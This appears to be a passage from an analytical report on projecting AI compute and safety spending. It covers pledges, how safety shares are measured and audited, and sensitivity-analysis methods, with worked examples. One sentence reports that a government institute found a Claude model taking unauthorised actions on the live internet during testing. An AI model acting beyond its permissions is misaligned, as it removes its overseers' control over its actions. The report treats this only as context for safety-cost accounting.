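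Lee and Greenbaum consider several other factors minor. The split between training and serving customers, for example, affects when revenue arrives more than how much the industry must build. They also consider on-site power plants minor. The IEA finds that a data centre running on its own gas plant needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its demand. If every new data centre did this at the same cost per kilowatt, the $358bn power bill would rise by between $107bn and $251bn, which is at most 3.3% of the total.

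Goldman Sachs has a commercial interest in a large build-out because investment banks earn fees from arranging the loans and share sales that would pay for it. The arithmetic holds up well enough that any optimism is more likely to be in the Nvidia revenue estimates, which readers can't reproduce from the study.

### Starting from models, investment or electricity

Epoch AI projected spending on the largest training run to estimate how many AI models would exceed the compute thresholds that regulators use. It calculated the run's compute by multiplying the cost of the computing cluster by the computation each dollar buys and by the length of the run. Its median assumptions are that each year cluster cost triples, computation per dollar grows by a factor of 1.3 and training runs get 13% longer. Together these multiply training compute by about 4.4 a year, close to the historical trend of 4.6.

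Epoch AI lists its six inputs in a table and marks whether each one varies between scenarios. Investment in the largest run, the number of notable models a year and the number of models near the largest run vary. Epoch AI uses the same assumptions about computation per dollar, the length of a run and the historical distribution of compute across models in every scenario, but it treats these inputs as uncertain and includes that uncertainty in the range around each scenario. The table therefore shows that different assumptions about chip prices do not contribute to the gap between scenarios.

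| Scenario | Cost of largest cluster in 2030 | Growth in that cost after 2030 | Notable models in 2030 | Notable models above 10²⁶ operations by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30bn | None | 68 | 61 |
| Median | $200bn | 20% a year | 162 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1tn | 30% a year | 310 | 528 |

Epoch AI originally assumed that clusters would cost about $300bn in the median scenario and $2tn in the aggressive one. It then added up the power that all the training runs would need in 2030, found the totals unreasonably high, and cut both cost assumptions. Even after the cut, the aggressive scenario needs about 700 gigawatts for training, while estimates of all AI power demand in 2030 centre on about 100. Epoch AI considers that plausible but unlikely. Adding up the power was a useful check because each assumption had looked reasonable on its own, and the problem was only visible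 in the total. Each cluster cost is the purchase price of a single installation, so it isn't comparable with Goldman Sachs's yearly totals.

Economists can also work backwards from what companies spend to what they must believe. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), use the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. They track the stock of AI capital with a standard equation:

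*K*(*t* + 1) = (1 − *δ*) × *K*(*t*) + *I*(*t*)

In this equation, *K* is the value of the capital, *I* is investment and *δ* is the fraction of the capital lost each year. Here *δ* is 25%, to represent a four-year chip life. The capital declines more gradually than if every chip were retired after four years, and 32% of the original capital remains at that point. Under either rule, keeping the stock stable requires new investment equal to a quarter of its value each year.

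The five companies invested $155bn in 2022. Wachter and Wachter assume that this was just enough to replace worn-out capital, which implies a capital stock of $620bn. They put total investment from 2024 to 2027, both actual and expected, at $2,452bn. If the companies expect at least to earn back their costs, the productivity of the AI sector must have risen by a factor of about 2.7. Wachter and Wachter then assume a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030.

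| Further jumps | Probability | Added GDP growth by 2030 | Yearly AI investment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5 percentage points | $441bn |
| One | 50% | 20 percentage points | $1,186bn |
| Two | 25% | 58 percentage points | $3,192bn |

With no further jump, investment eventually falls to less than half of the $1,090bn projected for 2027, because the companies would have finished expanding and would only be replacing what they had. Goldman Sachs's baseline, by contrast, rises every year because it starts from expected chip sales, which rise every year.

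Much of the result depends on the 2027 figure. None of the five companies has given formal guidance for that year, and the authors' own estimate makes up 44% of the four-year total. If 2027 investment only matched the $755bn expected for 2026, the implied productivity jump would be about 2.4 instead of 2.7.

A more basic weakness is that the method assumes the companies are right. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the spending could be a bubble, or that each company could be building for customers that only one of them can win. Their result is therefore not evidence that the spending is justified. It also differs greatly from estimates based on the tasks AI can perform, such as one they cite by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who found a productivity gain of only about 0.7 percentage points over ten years. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and one of its authors works at Point72, an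 investment firm.

The IEA projects electricity use, which is easier to compare with physical limits than spending is. Its *Energy demand from AI* (April 2025) sets out a Base Case and three alternatives. AI use grows faster in Lift-Off, chips and software save more energy in High Efficiency, and slower adoption or tighter bottlenecks limit growth in Headwinds. In the Base Case, data centres use about 1,200 terawatt-hours in 2035. The range across the cases is 700 to 1,700 terawatt-hours, according to *The International Energy Agency examines the energy costs and potential savings*, so the highest is about 2.4 times the lowest.

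The IEA published its latest projections in the World Energy Outlook on 19 November 2026. Its central case for data centres, *The Stated Policies Scenario* (2026), reflects policies that governments have adopted or proposed. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that data-centre electricity use reaches 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, about twice today's level. The IEA's projection for 2030 was 945 terawatt-hours in the April 2025 edition and 950 in an update a year later.

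The 2030 figure has risen by only 6%, although the largest technology companies expected to increase their capital spending by about 75% in 2026. Bottlenecks explain much of this gap. According to the newsletter article *The IEA Weighs in*, the April 2026 update made only one significant revision, lowering the near-term path for Lift-Off because of physical limits that the IEA expects to ease later. The IEA also suggested that demand after 2030 could exceed its earlier high case.

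The IEA's supply limits lead to a smaller build-out than Goldman Sachs projects. TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı* reports that the IEA expects the world to add 120 gigawatts of data centres by 2030, doubling the current total. The chips in Goldman Sachs's baseline would draw about 148 gigawatts by then if none had retired. The gap in spending is wider. Asianet Newsable puts the IEA's figure for further data-centre investment by 2030 at $4tn, while Goldman Sachs's baseline totals $5.2tn for 2027 to 2030 alone, even though the IEA's figure covers all data centres and not just those for AI.

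### What changes after 2030

Very few published projections of compute reach decades into the future. Goldman Sachs's projection ends in 2031, and the IEA's cases end in 2035. Epoch AI gives growth rates for the years after 2030 but focuses on the period before. Wachter and Wachter are the only ones of these four to reach 2050, and they mainly project GDP, not a compute budget. They simulate 10,000 possible futures with a 4% chance of a productivity jump each year, and they infer that probability from stock prices. In the scenario with no jump in 2029 or 2030, AI adds an average of about 30% to GDP by 2050, but the middle 80% of outcomes runs from 5% to 58%.

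One reason for the shortage is that growth has to slow and nobody knows when. In Epoch AI's median scenario, the cost of the largest cluster triples each year until 2030 and then grows by 20% a year, reaching about $500bn in 2035. If the tripling lasted one more year, the 2035 figure would be about $1.24tn. An error of one year in the date of the slowdown changes every later figure by a factor of 2.5.

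Replacement also takes up more of the budget when growth slows. Suppose a company's chip purchases have been growing by 25% a year and its chips last four years. Replacements make up 41% of this year's purchases, and the rest expand its fleet. If purchases had been growing by 5% a year, replacements would make up 82%. A rough estimate of chip life can therefore be good enough when purchases are growing quickly, but when growth is slow, chip life determines most of the spending.

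Over 20 years, a company with four-year chips has to buy its fleet five times. If the fleet costs $10bn each time, the total is $50bn. But if the company only needs to maintain the same computing capacity, and a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computation each year as the year before, the five purchases cost about $15bn. The analyst has to decide whether the company keeps its budget or its capacity constant. This is a structural assumption, a choice about the form of the model, and in this example it changes the 20-year total more than whether chips last four years or six.

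Compute prices for the 2030s and 2040s have to be extrapolated because no company has published contract prices that far ahead. Anthropic gives a total for its commitments after 2030, but not a price per unit. Epoch AI estimates that computation per dollar grows by a factor of 1.3 each year, which it notes is close to an earlier estimate of 1.4. Over 15 years, computation per dollar would grow about 51-fold at the lower rate and about 156-fold at the higher rate.

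### An invented developer for worked examples

The worked examples use an invented AI company, the illustrative developer, because real companies' figures change too often and leave out too much. The developer spends $10bn on compute in year 0. That spending grows by 25% a year for ten years and then by 5% a year for another ten. The developer devotes a constant 6% of its compute spending to safety.

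These numbers are invented and are not a forecast for any company. Growth of 25% is much slower than the leading developers' recent growth, and the slowdown in year 10 is arbitrary. The 6% echoes Anthropic's reported safety share but applies to all compute spending, not just research and development.

| Period | Growth per year | Compute spending in final year | Total compute spending | Safety spending at 6% |
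|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1 to 10 | 25% | $93bn | $416bn | $25bn |
| Years 11 to 20 | 5% | $152bn | $1,230bn | $74bn |
| Years 1 to 20 | | | $1,646bn | $99bn |

The totals leave out year 0 and are undiscounted, so a dollar spent in year 20 counts as much as one in year 1. About three-quarters of the spending comes in the second decade, even though growth is much slower then, because yearly spending grows more than ninefold in the first. The two growth rates represent all other factors, including demand, chip prices, chip life and the limits on supply and funding.

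## How safety spending is counted and projected

The illustrative developer's 6% safety share looks like a single assumption, but for a real company it combines several. Safety compute in year *t* is the product of three numbers:

*S*(*t*) = *C*(*t*) × *r*(*t*) × *s*(*t*)

Here *C*(*t*) is total compute spending, *r*(*t*) is the fraction of it that goes to research and development, and *s*(*t*) is the fraction of research compute that goes to safety. A company can determine *C*(*t*) from its suppliers' invoices, but it has to estimate *r*(*t*) and *s*(*t*) by sorting its own work into categories, and two companies doing identical work could sort it differently. *S*(*t*) excludes researchers' pay, outside grants and the cost of monitoring models in use.

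### What counts as safety work

Developers have no agreed definition of safety work, and much of their research serves two purposes. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it both less likely to cause harm and easier to sell. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for US regulation from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that most research is probably a mixture of safety and capability work, and that a regulator would struggle to separate the two because the company knows far more about its own projects.

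Recent attempts at a definition start from capability work because their purpose is to limit it. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count a harmless project as capability work than miss one that speeds up AI progress. They also treat activities that use little compute as negligible. These choices suit a cap on capability research but measure safety effort poorly, since much safety research uses little compute. Westover and Sheffield would also exclude narrow product development from capability work, so the remaining work is not all safety.

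Dean and Larsen propose that companies log every research job with its owner, chips, code and data. AI classifiers and human reviewers would then sort the jobs. Anything that improves capability would count as capability work, even if it also improves safety. Rules like this can greatly change the measured safety share. Suppose 4% of a company's research compute goes to pure safety work, 2% to work that mainly serves safety but helps capability a little, and 10% to work that serves both equally. The safety share would be 4% under this rule, but 16% if all three categories counted as safety.

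| Rule for work with two purposes | Safety share of research compute |
|---|---|
| Any benefit to capability makes it capability work | 4% |
| Main purpose decides, and ties count as capability | 6% |
| Main purpose decides, and ties are split evenly | 11% |
| Main purpose decides, and ties count as safety | 16% |

Monitoring raises a similar problem. Developers run classifiers that check for misuse while customers use a model, and Dean and Larsen list these separately from research. In their example of a company that is not slowing down, classifiers and non-capability research each take 4% of all compute, so the safety share is 4% or 8%, depending on whether classifiers count. In their example of a slowdown, serving customers grows from 19% of compute to 51%, and classifiers grow from 4% to 11%. In both cases, classifiers use a little over a fifth as much compute as serving customers does.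 The figures are invented, but it makes sense that monitoring would grow with customer use. A projection should probably tie monitoring to customer compute and safety research to the research budget.

### Anthropic's July 2026 measurement

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) contains one of the few published figures. Anthropic found that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July went to safety work. The share was about 12% for research carried out by AI itself. Soni reports that the company calls both figures conservative because they leave out compute that served safety and capability equally.

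The gap between the two percentages matters for projections. If the AI-run research is part of the same total, it used at most half of the research compute, because 12% of half is already 6% of the total. Suppose it used a quarter. The safety share of the other three-quarters would then be 4%. If AI-run research later grew to three-quarters of the compute and the 12% and 4% shares stayed the same, the overall safety share would rise to 10% even if the company's priorities had not changed.

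One week is also a small sample. Suppose safety work uses 6 of every 100 units of research compute, and a large training run uses 40. When the run ends and those chips go to customers, safety work uses 6 of 60 units, or 10%, even though the work itself hasn't changed. Anthropic plans to publish its measures regularly, which would show how much the share varies over time, and to let outside evaluators monitor metrics of this kind. The company expects its numbers to change if developers coordinate to slow frontier AI, so it does not present the 6% as a long-run constant.

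Monitoring AI agents takes people as well as compute. About 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, and automated checks sent about 50 high-priority cases a week to human reviewers. If the number of agents grew tenfold and the rate of high-priority cases per agent stayed the same, reviewers would get about 500 a week. Measuring safety spending as a share of compute would leave out the cost of their time.

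### The same spending over different totals

To convert Anthropic's 6% into a share of all its compute, an analyst needs the fraction of compute that goes to research. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1bn on research compute in 2025 and $2.7bn on serving customers, so about 60% went to research. These estimates draw on press reports of the company's finances, and Epoch AI calls them somewhat speculative. If the 6% share from July 2026 had applied throughout 2025, Anthropic would have spent about $246m on safety compute that year.

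| Total used as the denominator | Anthropic, 2025 | $246m as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Research compute | $4.1bn | 6.0% |
| Revenue | $4.5bn | 5.5% |
| All compute | $6.8bn | 3.6% |
| All expenses | $9.7bn | 2.5% |

Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 imply a higher research fraction. Between 66% and 73% of its compute spending went to training, research and internal use; the range reflects uncertainty about free public access. 6% of research compute is therefore 4.0% to 4.4% of all compute, or roughly $360m to $390m in six months.

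The research fraction varies between companies and over time. In Epoch AI's data, it was 79% for MiniMax and 95% for Z.ai, two Chinese developers with much smaller revenues, in parts of 2025. The fraction may fall as a developer gains customers. If it fell to 30%, a company that kept spending 6% of its research compute on safety would spend only 1.8% of its total compute on safety.

The choice also affects the illustrative developer's $99bn of safety spending over 20 years. If the 6% safety share applied only to research compute, and research compute were a constant 60% of the budget, the total would be $59bn.

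News reports can easily misstate the total that a safety percentage refers to. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that between 6% and 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went to safety monitoring. The company's figures were for safety work as a share of research compute. A reader who applied the 12% to all of Anthropic's 2025 compute would get $816m, more than three times the $246m implied by the company's 6%.

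### Pledges and proposals

OpenAI made the best-known safety pledge in 2023, when it said in *Introducing Superalignment* that it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The first goal of its new Superalignment team was to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a human. The pledge was in addition to OpenAI's existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT.

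OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured "to date", meaning by the time of the pledge. The South China Morning Post left out those words and described the pledge as 20% of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could include later purchases. The difference is large because the power capacity of OpenAI's data centres roughly tripled in 2024 and again in 2025. Measured in power, a fifth of its 2023 capacity would have been about 2% of its capacity two years later. It was also unclear from the pledge whether OpenAI would set aside a fifth of the secured chips for the whole four years or gradually use up a fixed amount of computation.

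About six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never allocated it the promised compute. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders had left. Even so, an outsider could not prove that the company broke its pledge. OpenAI had said it expected many teams to contribute, so it could count their work towards the 20%, and the four years do not end until mid-2027. The announcement also gave no baseline in chips or dollars and no way to check.

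*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that in 2024 Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Those budgets include salaries as well as compute, and "ethical use" is broader than the safety work that Anthropic measured. A third of Anthropic's 2025 research compute alone would have been about $1.4bn, more than five times the $246m estimate. But the company could have met part of the target by paying safety researchers, so the two figures do not show how far it fell short.

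The AI Futures Project proposes legal minimums for how companies divide all their compute. At least 70% would serve outside customers and at least 25% would go to published safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research. Safety would then take 83% of research compute, compared with the 6% that Anthropic reported. The safety minimum would start at around 5% of all compute, slightly more than the share implied by Anthropic's figure. The group chose a starting level low enough that the outcome would be tolerable even if companies used all of that compute for capability research.

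The group proposes to avoid arguments about definitions by requiring companies to publish the research. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay the full cost and share the results with its competitors, so it would have little reason to try. But companies may keep their best code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing it, which would make the research less useful. The group would therefore allow some exceptions and let researchers ask auditors for more. Publication also cannot ensure that the work is good, and a company could meet the minimum with useless computation. In its model, the group assumes that the 25% of compute spent on safety would advance capability as much as another 5% spent directly on capability research.

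| | Share for safety | Denominator | Period | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 20% | Compute secured by the date of the pledge | Four years | None stated |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2024 | At least a third | AI research and development budgets | None stated | None stated |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | About 5% at first, later 25% | All of a company's compute | Open-ended, with adjustments | Published work and outside auditors |

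A reported safety share of compute is only as reliable as the reported total. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that auditors must check both how a company uses the compute they can see and whether it has compute they can't see. A developer that left a data centre used for capability research out of its total would report a higher safety share without doing any more safety work.

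Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish audited figures, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects they have classed as non-capability work. They argue that extra auditing measures could hold the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. That may be accurate enough to enforce a slowdown that cuts capability research from 64% of compute to 19%, as in their examples. If they mean 6% of all compute, however, the error would be larger than the entire 4% that their first example gives to non-capability research, and the audit would be too imprecise to measure a safety budget that small.

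The think tank IFP suggests setting risk thresholds for automated AI research and encouraging any company that crosses one to move resources into safety research or into spreading the use of existing AI. Safety spending might then stay low for years and jump at a date nobody can predict. That date could affect a projection more than the share a company spends on safety today.

### Staff, grants and public budgets

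Staff numbers capture some of the work that compute shares miss. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, suggests that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Her estimate is rough and, like estimates of compute shares, depends on what counts as safety work. It also doesn't measure how much compute each person has.

Counting staff pay as well as compute can change the safety share considerably. In Epoch AI's figures, total staff costs at MiniMax and Z.ai equal 34% and 39% of their spending on research compute. Suppose a company spends $100m on research compute and $35m on staff, and safety gets 6% of the compute spending and 20% of the staff spending. Its safety spending is then $13m out of $135m, so it could accurately report a safety share of 9.6%, or 6% if it counted only compute.

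A grant to outside researchers may cover several years, so an analyst has to spread it over those years before comparing it with a developer's annual spending. Adding grants to company spending can also count the same money twice. For example, the AI Futures Project's proposal would let companies meet their safety minimum by donating compute to non-profits. The donation could then appear in both the company's figures and the recipient's.

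Government institutes do safety work that no company's accounts include. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported from its own testing, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute's share of the testing cost belongs in an estimate of what society spends on AI safety, but adding it to Anthropic's safety share would be misleading.

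### How different pledges diverge over ten years

Pledges that look similar when a company makes them can lead to very different spending. Suppose the illustrative developer makes its pledge in year 0, when it spends $10bn on compute, and its compute spending then grows by 25% a year. For simplicity, suppose also that each year's spending rents that year's capacity, and that each year a dollar rents 1.3 times as much computation as it did the year before.

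| Pledge | Safety spending in year 10 | Share of all compute in year 10 | Total, years 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% of each year's compute | $5.6bn | 6% | $25bn |
| 6% of research compute, as research falls evenly from 66% to 30% of the total | $1.7bn | 1.8% | $10bn |
| $0.6bn a year | $0.6bn | 0.6% | $6bn |
| 20% of year-0 capacity, every year | $0.15bn | 0.16% | $6.2bn |

The 20% pledge provides the most computation for safety at first, but it is fixed at 20% of the developer's original capacity. Total capacity grows by about 63% a year, because the developer spends more and each dollar buys more. By year 3, a pledge of 6% of each year's compute would provide more computation for safety. By year 4, when a pledge like OpenAI's would end, 20% of the original capacity would be 2.9% of the total. If compute doubled every six months, as Gan assumes for a period of very rapid AI progress,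 that share would fall to 5% after one year.

With the fixed sum of $0.6bn, safety researchers can rent almost 14 times as much computation in year 10 as in year 0, even though their share shrinks. That could be plenty for research whose computing needs stay roughly constant, but too little for testing that grows with the number and size of models. A percentage alone does not show how much safety work a developer needs.

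A pledge of a fixed share of compute spending is also more sensitive to errors in the growth forecast than a pledge of a fixed sum. If the developer's compute spending grew by 15% a year instead of 25%, a pledge of 6% of that spending would provide $2.4bn for safety in year 10 instead of $5.6bn. The fixed sum would still provide $0.6bn. Under a fixed share, the safety team therefore bears much of the risk of slower growth, which the company would bear under a fixed sum.

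## How to find the assumptions that drive a projection

The illustrative developer's projection needs five numbers: its starting budget, two growth rates, the year in which growth slows, and its safety share. Analysts can use several methods to find which numbers matter most. These methods require different inputs and can rank the same assumptions differently.

### Changing one assumption at a time

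The simplest method is to change one assumption at a time while holding the others fixed. This takes one baseline run of the model, plus two runs for each assumption, one at a low value and one at a high value. The total is 2*k* + 1 runs for *k* assumptions, or seven for the three assumptions below.

| Assumption | Low, baseline, high | Total compute, years 1 to 20 | Total safety spending |
|---|---|---|---|
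| First-decade growth | 20%, 25%, 30% | $1,129bn to $2,375bn | $68bn to $142bn |
| Later growth | 0%, 5%, 10% | $1,347bn to $2,048bn | $81bn to $123bn |
| Safety share | 3%, 6%, 12% | $1,646bn (no change) | $49bn to $197bn |

Analysts often draw these results as a tornado chart, which has a horizontal bar for each assumption, with the longest at the top. Which assumption is at the top depends on the output being projected. For total compute, it is first-decade growth, which matters more than later growth because it sets the level from which the second decade starts. For safety spending, it is the safety share, which has no effect on total compute.

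The assumptions that matter most can also change with the year being projected. Epoch AI ran a test of this kind on its projection of how many AI models would exceed 10²⁶ operations. In the early years, the count depended heavily on how many models came close in size to the largest training run. By 2030 that assumption hardly mattered, because the largest runs would be far above the threshold and most models that crossed it would be much smaller than those runs. A regulator hiring staff for 2027 would therefore need to study different assumptions from one hiring for 2030.

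The method's main weakness is that it can't show interactions between assumptions. For the illustrative developer, raising first-decade growth to 30% adds $44bn to safety spending, and raising the safety share to 12% adds $99bn. Adding both increases to the baseline gives $241bn. But with 30% growth and a 12% share together, the developer would spend $285bn, which is well beyond the end of either bar. This is about $44bn more than the $241bn because the higher share would also apply to the extra compute.

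*How to avoid a perfunctory sensitivity analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) uses geometry to show how much an analyst misses by varying one assumption at a time. If each assumption is a dimension, all the possible combinations fill a box. One-at-a-time tests stay on lines through the centre, so they never leave the largest ball that fits inside the box. With two assumptions, the ball is a circle that covers 79% of a square. With three it fills 52% of the box, and with ten only about 0.25%, so nearly all the combinations are in the corners, which the tests never reach. *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (Saltelli and colleagues, 2019) reviewed highly cited papers and found that 42% failed to explore their assumptions properly.

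For a small model like the illustrative developer's, the method still gives a sensible ranking. Its main error is understating the extremes.

### Elasticities and switching values

An elasticity is the percentage change in a result when an assumption rises by 1%:

*e* = (Δ*Y* / *Y*) / (Δ*x* / *x*)

Here *Y* is the result and *x* is the assumption. Calculating an elasticity takes only a baseline and a small change in *x*, and because the elasticity has no units, it looks like a fair way to compare different kinds of assumptions. For the developer's safety spending, the elasticity is 1.9 for first-decade growth, 1.0 for the safety share and 0.2 for later growth. First-decade growth therefore ranks above the safety share, whereas the tornado chart ranks them the other way around. Both rankings are correct. A given percentage change in first-decade growth has a larger effect than the same percentage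 change in the safety share, but the safety share could plausibly double, while first-decade growth of 50% a year is far outside the range tested.

Elasticities are especially awkward for growth rates. A 1% rise takes first-decade growth from 25% to 25.25%, but later growth only from 5% to 5.05%. That makes the early rate look about nine times as important as the later one. Raising the early rate by one percentage point instead adds $127bn to total compute, and raising the later rate by the same amount adds $71bn, a ratio of less than two.

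When a model multiplies its inputs, elasticities can't be used to rank them. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, projects the world's stock of AI compute by multiplying yearly growth in chip efficiency (1.35 times) by yearly growth in chip production (1.65 times). Raising either factor by 1% has the same effect on the projection. But Dean expects a shortage of silicon wafers to slow production growth to about 1.25 times a year after 2027. Over three years, that change alone would reduce the increase in compute from about elevenfold to about fivefold.

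A switching value is the value of an assumption at which the conclusion reverses, so the analyst has to state the conclusion first. Suppose the developer can pay for at most $2,000bn of compute over the 20 years, and its safety plan needs at least $75bn.

| Assumption | Baseline | Compute becomes unaffordable | Safety plan falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-decade growth | 25% | Above 27.6% | Below 21.3% |
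| Later growth | 5% | Above 9.5% | Only if spending shrinks by more than 2% a year |
| Safety share | 6% | No effect | Below 4.6% |

The analyst doesn't have to guess a range for each assumption, because readers can judge whether the switching value is plausible. A safety share below 4.6% is certainly plausible. Anthropic's reported 6% of research compute works out to 4.0% to 4.4% of all its compute, so a developer that confused the two totals would miss its target.

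Switching values, like one-at-a-time tests, can miss the combined effect of changes in several assumptions. If the developer's spending grew by 27% a year and then by 7%, neither rate would reach its switching value, but total compute would cost $2,080bn, which the developer could not afford.

### Monte Carlo simulation

Monte Carlo simulation varies all the assumptions at once. The analyst gives each one a probability distribution, draws a value from each at random, runs the model, and repeats this thousands of times. The analyst can then use the distribution of results to estimate how likely the developer is to exceed its limit. Metropolis and Ulam (1949) described the technique in *The Monte Carlo Method*, which dealt mainly with problems in physics.

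If every value in the developer's three ranges is equally likely and the assumptions are independent, total compute averages about $1,700bn with a standard deviation of $420bn, and exceeds $2,000bn in about 24% of cases. The sampling error in the average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of draws, so with 10,000 draws the average is accurate to within a few billion dollars.

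That accuracy can mislead readers, because more draws do not improve the assumed distributions. Average safety spending in this simulation is $127bn, well above the $99bn baseline. Most of the difference arises because the safety share is drawn evenly between 3% and 12%, which gives an average of 7.5% rather than the baseline 6%. If the analyst instead assumed that halving the 6% share was as likely as doubling it, and drew evenly on a logarithmic scale, the average share would be about 6.5% and average safety spending would fall to $110bn. Nobody has good evidence for choosing between these two distributions, and the choice changes average spending by $17bn.

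A simulation also treats any number the analyst doesn't vary as certain. By itself, it shows how uncertain the result is, but not which assumption causes the uncertainty.

### Morris screening and Sobol indices

Some models have too many assumptions to study each one carefully. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts when AI will fully automate coding, has 33 parameters, according to *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that tests the capabilities of AI systems. Trying every combination of a low and a high value for each parameter would take 8.6 billion runs.

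Morris (1991), in *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments*, offers a cheap way to find the few that deserve attention. The analyst starts from a random combination of values and changes one assumption by a fixed step, Δ. The effect of that step is:

*EE*ᵢ = [*Y*(*x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ + Δ, …, *x*ₖ) − *Y*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₖ)] / Δ

The analyst then changes a second assumption without undoing the first, and continues until every assumption has changed once. For a model with *k* assumptions, one such path takes *k* + 1 runs. Ten paths through a 33-parameter model take 340 runs and measure each assumption's effect ten times, each time from a different starting point.

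An assumption with a large average effect is important. If its effect also varies a lot between paths, it interacts with other assumptions or affects the result nonlinearly. For example, raising the developer's safety share from 3% to 12% adds $102bn to safety spending if first-decade growth is 20%, but $214bn if growth is 30%. Positive and negative effects can cancel out when averaged, so later users of the method usually average the absolute values. Morris screening is good for discarding unimportant assumptions, but it doesn't measure how much of the uncertainty each remaining assumption causes.

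Sobol indices do measure this. Sobol (1993), in *Sensitivity Estimates for Nonlinear Mathematical Models*, divides the variance of a result among the assumptions and their interactions. Variance is the square of the standard deviation. The first-order index of assumption *X*ᵢ is:

*S*ᵢ = Var[E(*Y* | *X*ᵢ)] / Var(*Y*)

To calculate the index for *X*ᵢ, the analyst fixes *X*ᵢ at one value, averages the result over all the other assumptions, and repeats this for other values of *X*ᵢ to see how much the average varies. The index is the fraction of the result's variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned the true value of *X*ᵢ.

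Homma and Saltelli (1996) added the total-effect index, which includes interactions:

*T*ᵢ = E[Var(*Y* | *X*₋ᵢ)] / Var(*Y*)

Here *X*₋ᵢ means every assumption except *X*ᵢ. This index is the fraction of the variance that would remain, on average, if someone learned the values of all the other assumptions. If it is close to zero, the analyst can safely fix *X*ᵢ at any value in its range. The difference between the two indices measures how much *X*ᵢ matters through its interactions with other assumptions.

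These are the indices for the illustrative developer, using the same evenly spread ranges as in the simulation:

| Assumption | Total compute, first-order | Total compute, total effect | Safety spending, first-order | Safety spending, total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-decade growth | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Later growth | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Safety share | 0 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

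For safety spending, the first-order indices add up to 0.96, so interactions account for only 4% of the variance. The extra $44bn from combining high growth with a high share has little effect on this figure because variance averages over all the combinations, and few of them have both values near those highs. A small interaction index could therefore mislead an analyst who worries mainly about the worst cases.

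Estimating both indices usually takes *N*(*k* + 2) runs, where *k* is the number of parameters and *N* is often a thousand or more. With 33 parameters and *N* = 1,000, that comes to 35,000 runs, which is manageable for a spreadsheet projection but can be impractical for a model that takes an hour to run. A bigger problem is that the indices assume independent inputs. If two assumptions are correlated, there is no unique way to divide the variance between them.

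### Finding the combinations in which a plan fails

In robust decision making, which Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) set out in the RAND study *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, the analyst starts from a plan rather than a result, as in the methods so far, and looks for the conditions in which the plan would fail. The analyst runs the model for thousands of combinations of assumptions and marks the ones in which the plan fails. This suits cases where people can't agree on probabilities, because the analyst doesn't have to claim to know how likely each combination is.

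The next step is scenario discovery. In *Thinking inside the box*, Bryant and Lempert (2010) use an algorithm to search for simple conditions that most of the failures share. They judge a set of conditions partly by its coverage, the fraction of all failures that meet the conditions, and its density, the fraction of cases meeting them that are failures. They also want the set to be small enough for people to understand.

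| First-decade growth | Later growth | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 27% | Above 4% | 70% | 93% |
| Above 26% | Above 2% | 92% | 69% |

In this example, the plan fails if the illustrative developer's total compute spending exceeds $2,000bn. The plan nearly always fails when the narrower conditions hold, but they miss 30% of the failures. The wider conditions cover almost all the failures but also include more cases where the plan succeeds. Either set is more useful to a manager than two separate switching values, because it describes a combination to watch for.

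Scenario discovery only partly avoids the problem of probabilities, because coverage and density depend on which combinations the analyst ran. Testing many more cases of fast growth would change both numbers. Simple limits may also describe the shape of real failures badly. Here the true boundary is a slope, because when early growth is faster, slower later growth is enough to break the budget.

### When the form of the model decides the result

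All these methods vary the numbers in a model but usually leave its structure unchanged. If the illustrative developer's growth fell evenly from 25% in year 1 to 5% in year 20, instead of dropping abruptly after year 10, total compute spending would be $1,508bn, only 8% lower. Spending in year 20 would also be similar, at $159bn instead of $152bn. But spending in year 10 would be $63bn instead of $93bn, which would matter a lot to anyone financing a data centre for that year.

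The tornado chart also omitted the date of the slowdown. Moving it two years earlier gives a total of $1,244bn, and moving it two years later gives $2,137bn, a wider range than the one for later growth. If growth never slowed, the total would be $4,287bn, far above any total from the growth-rate tests.

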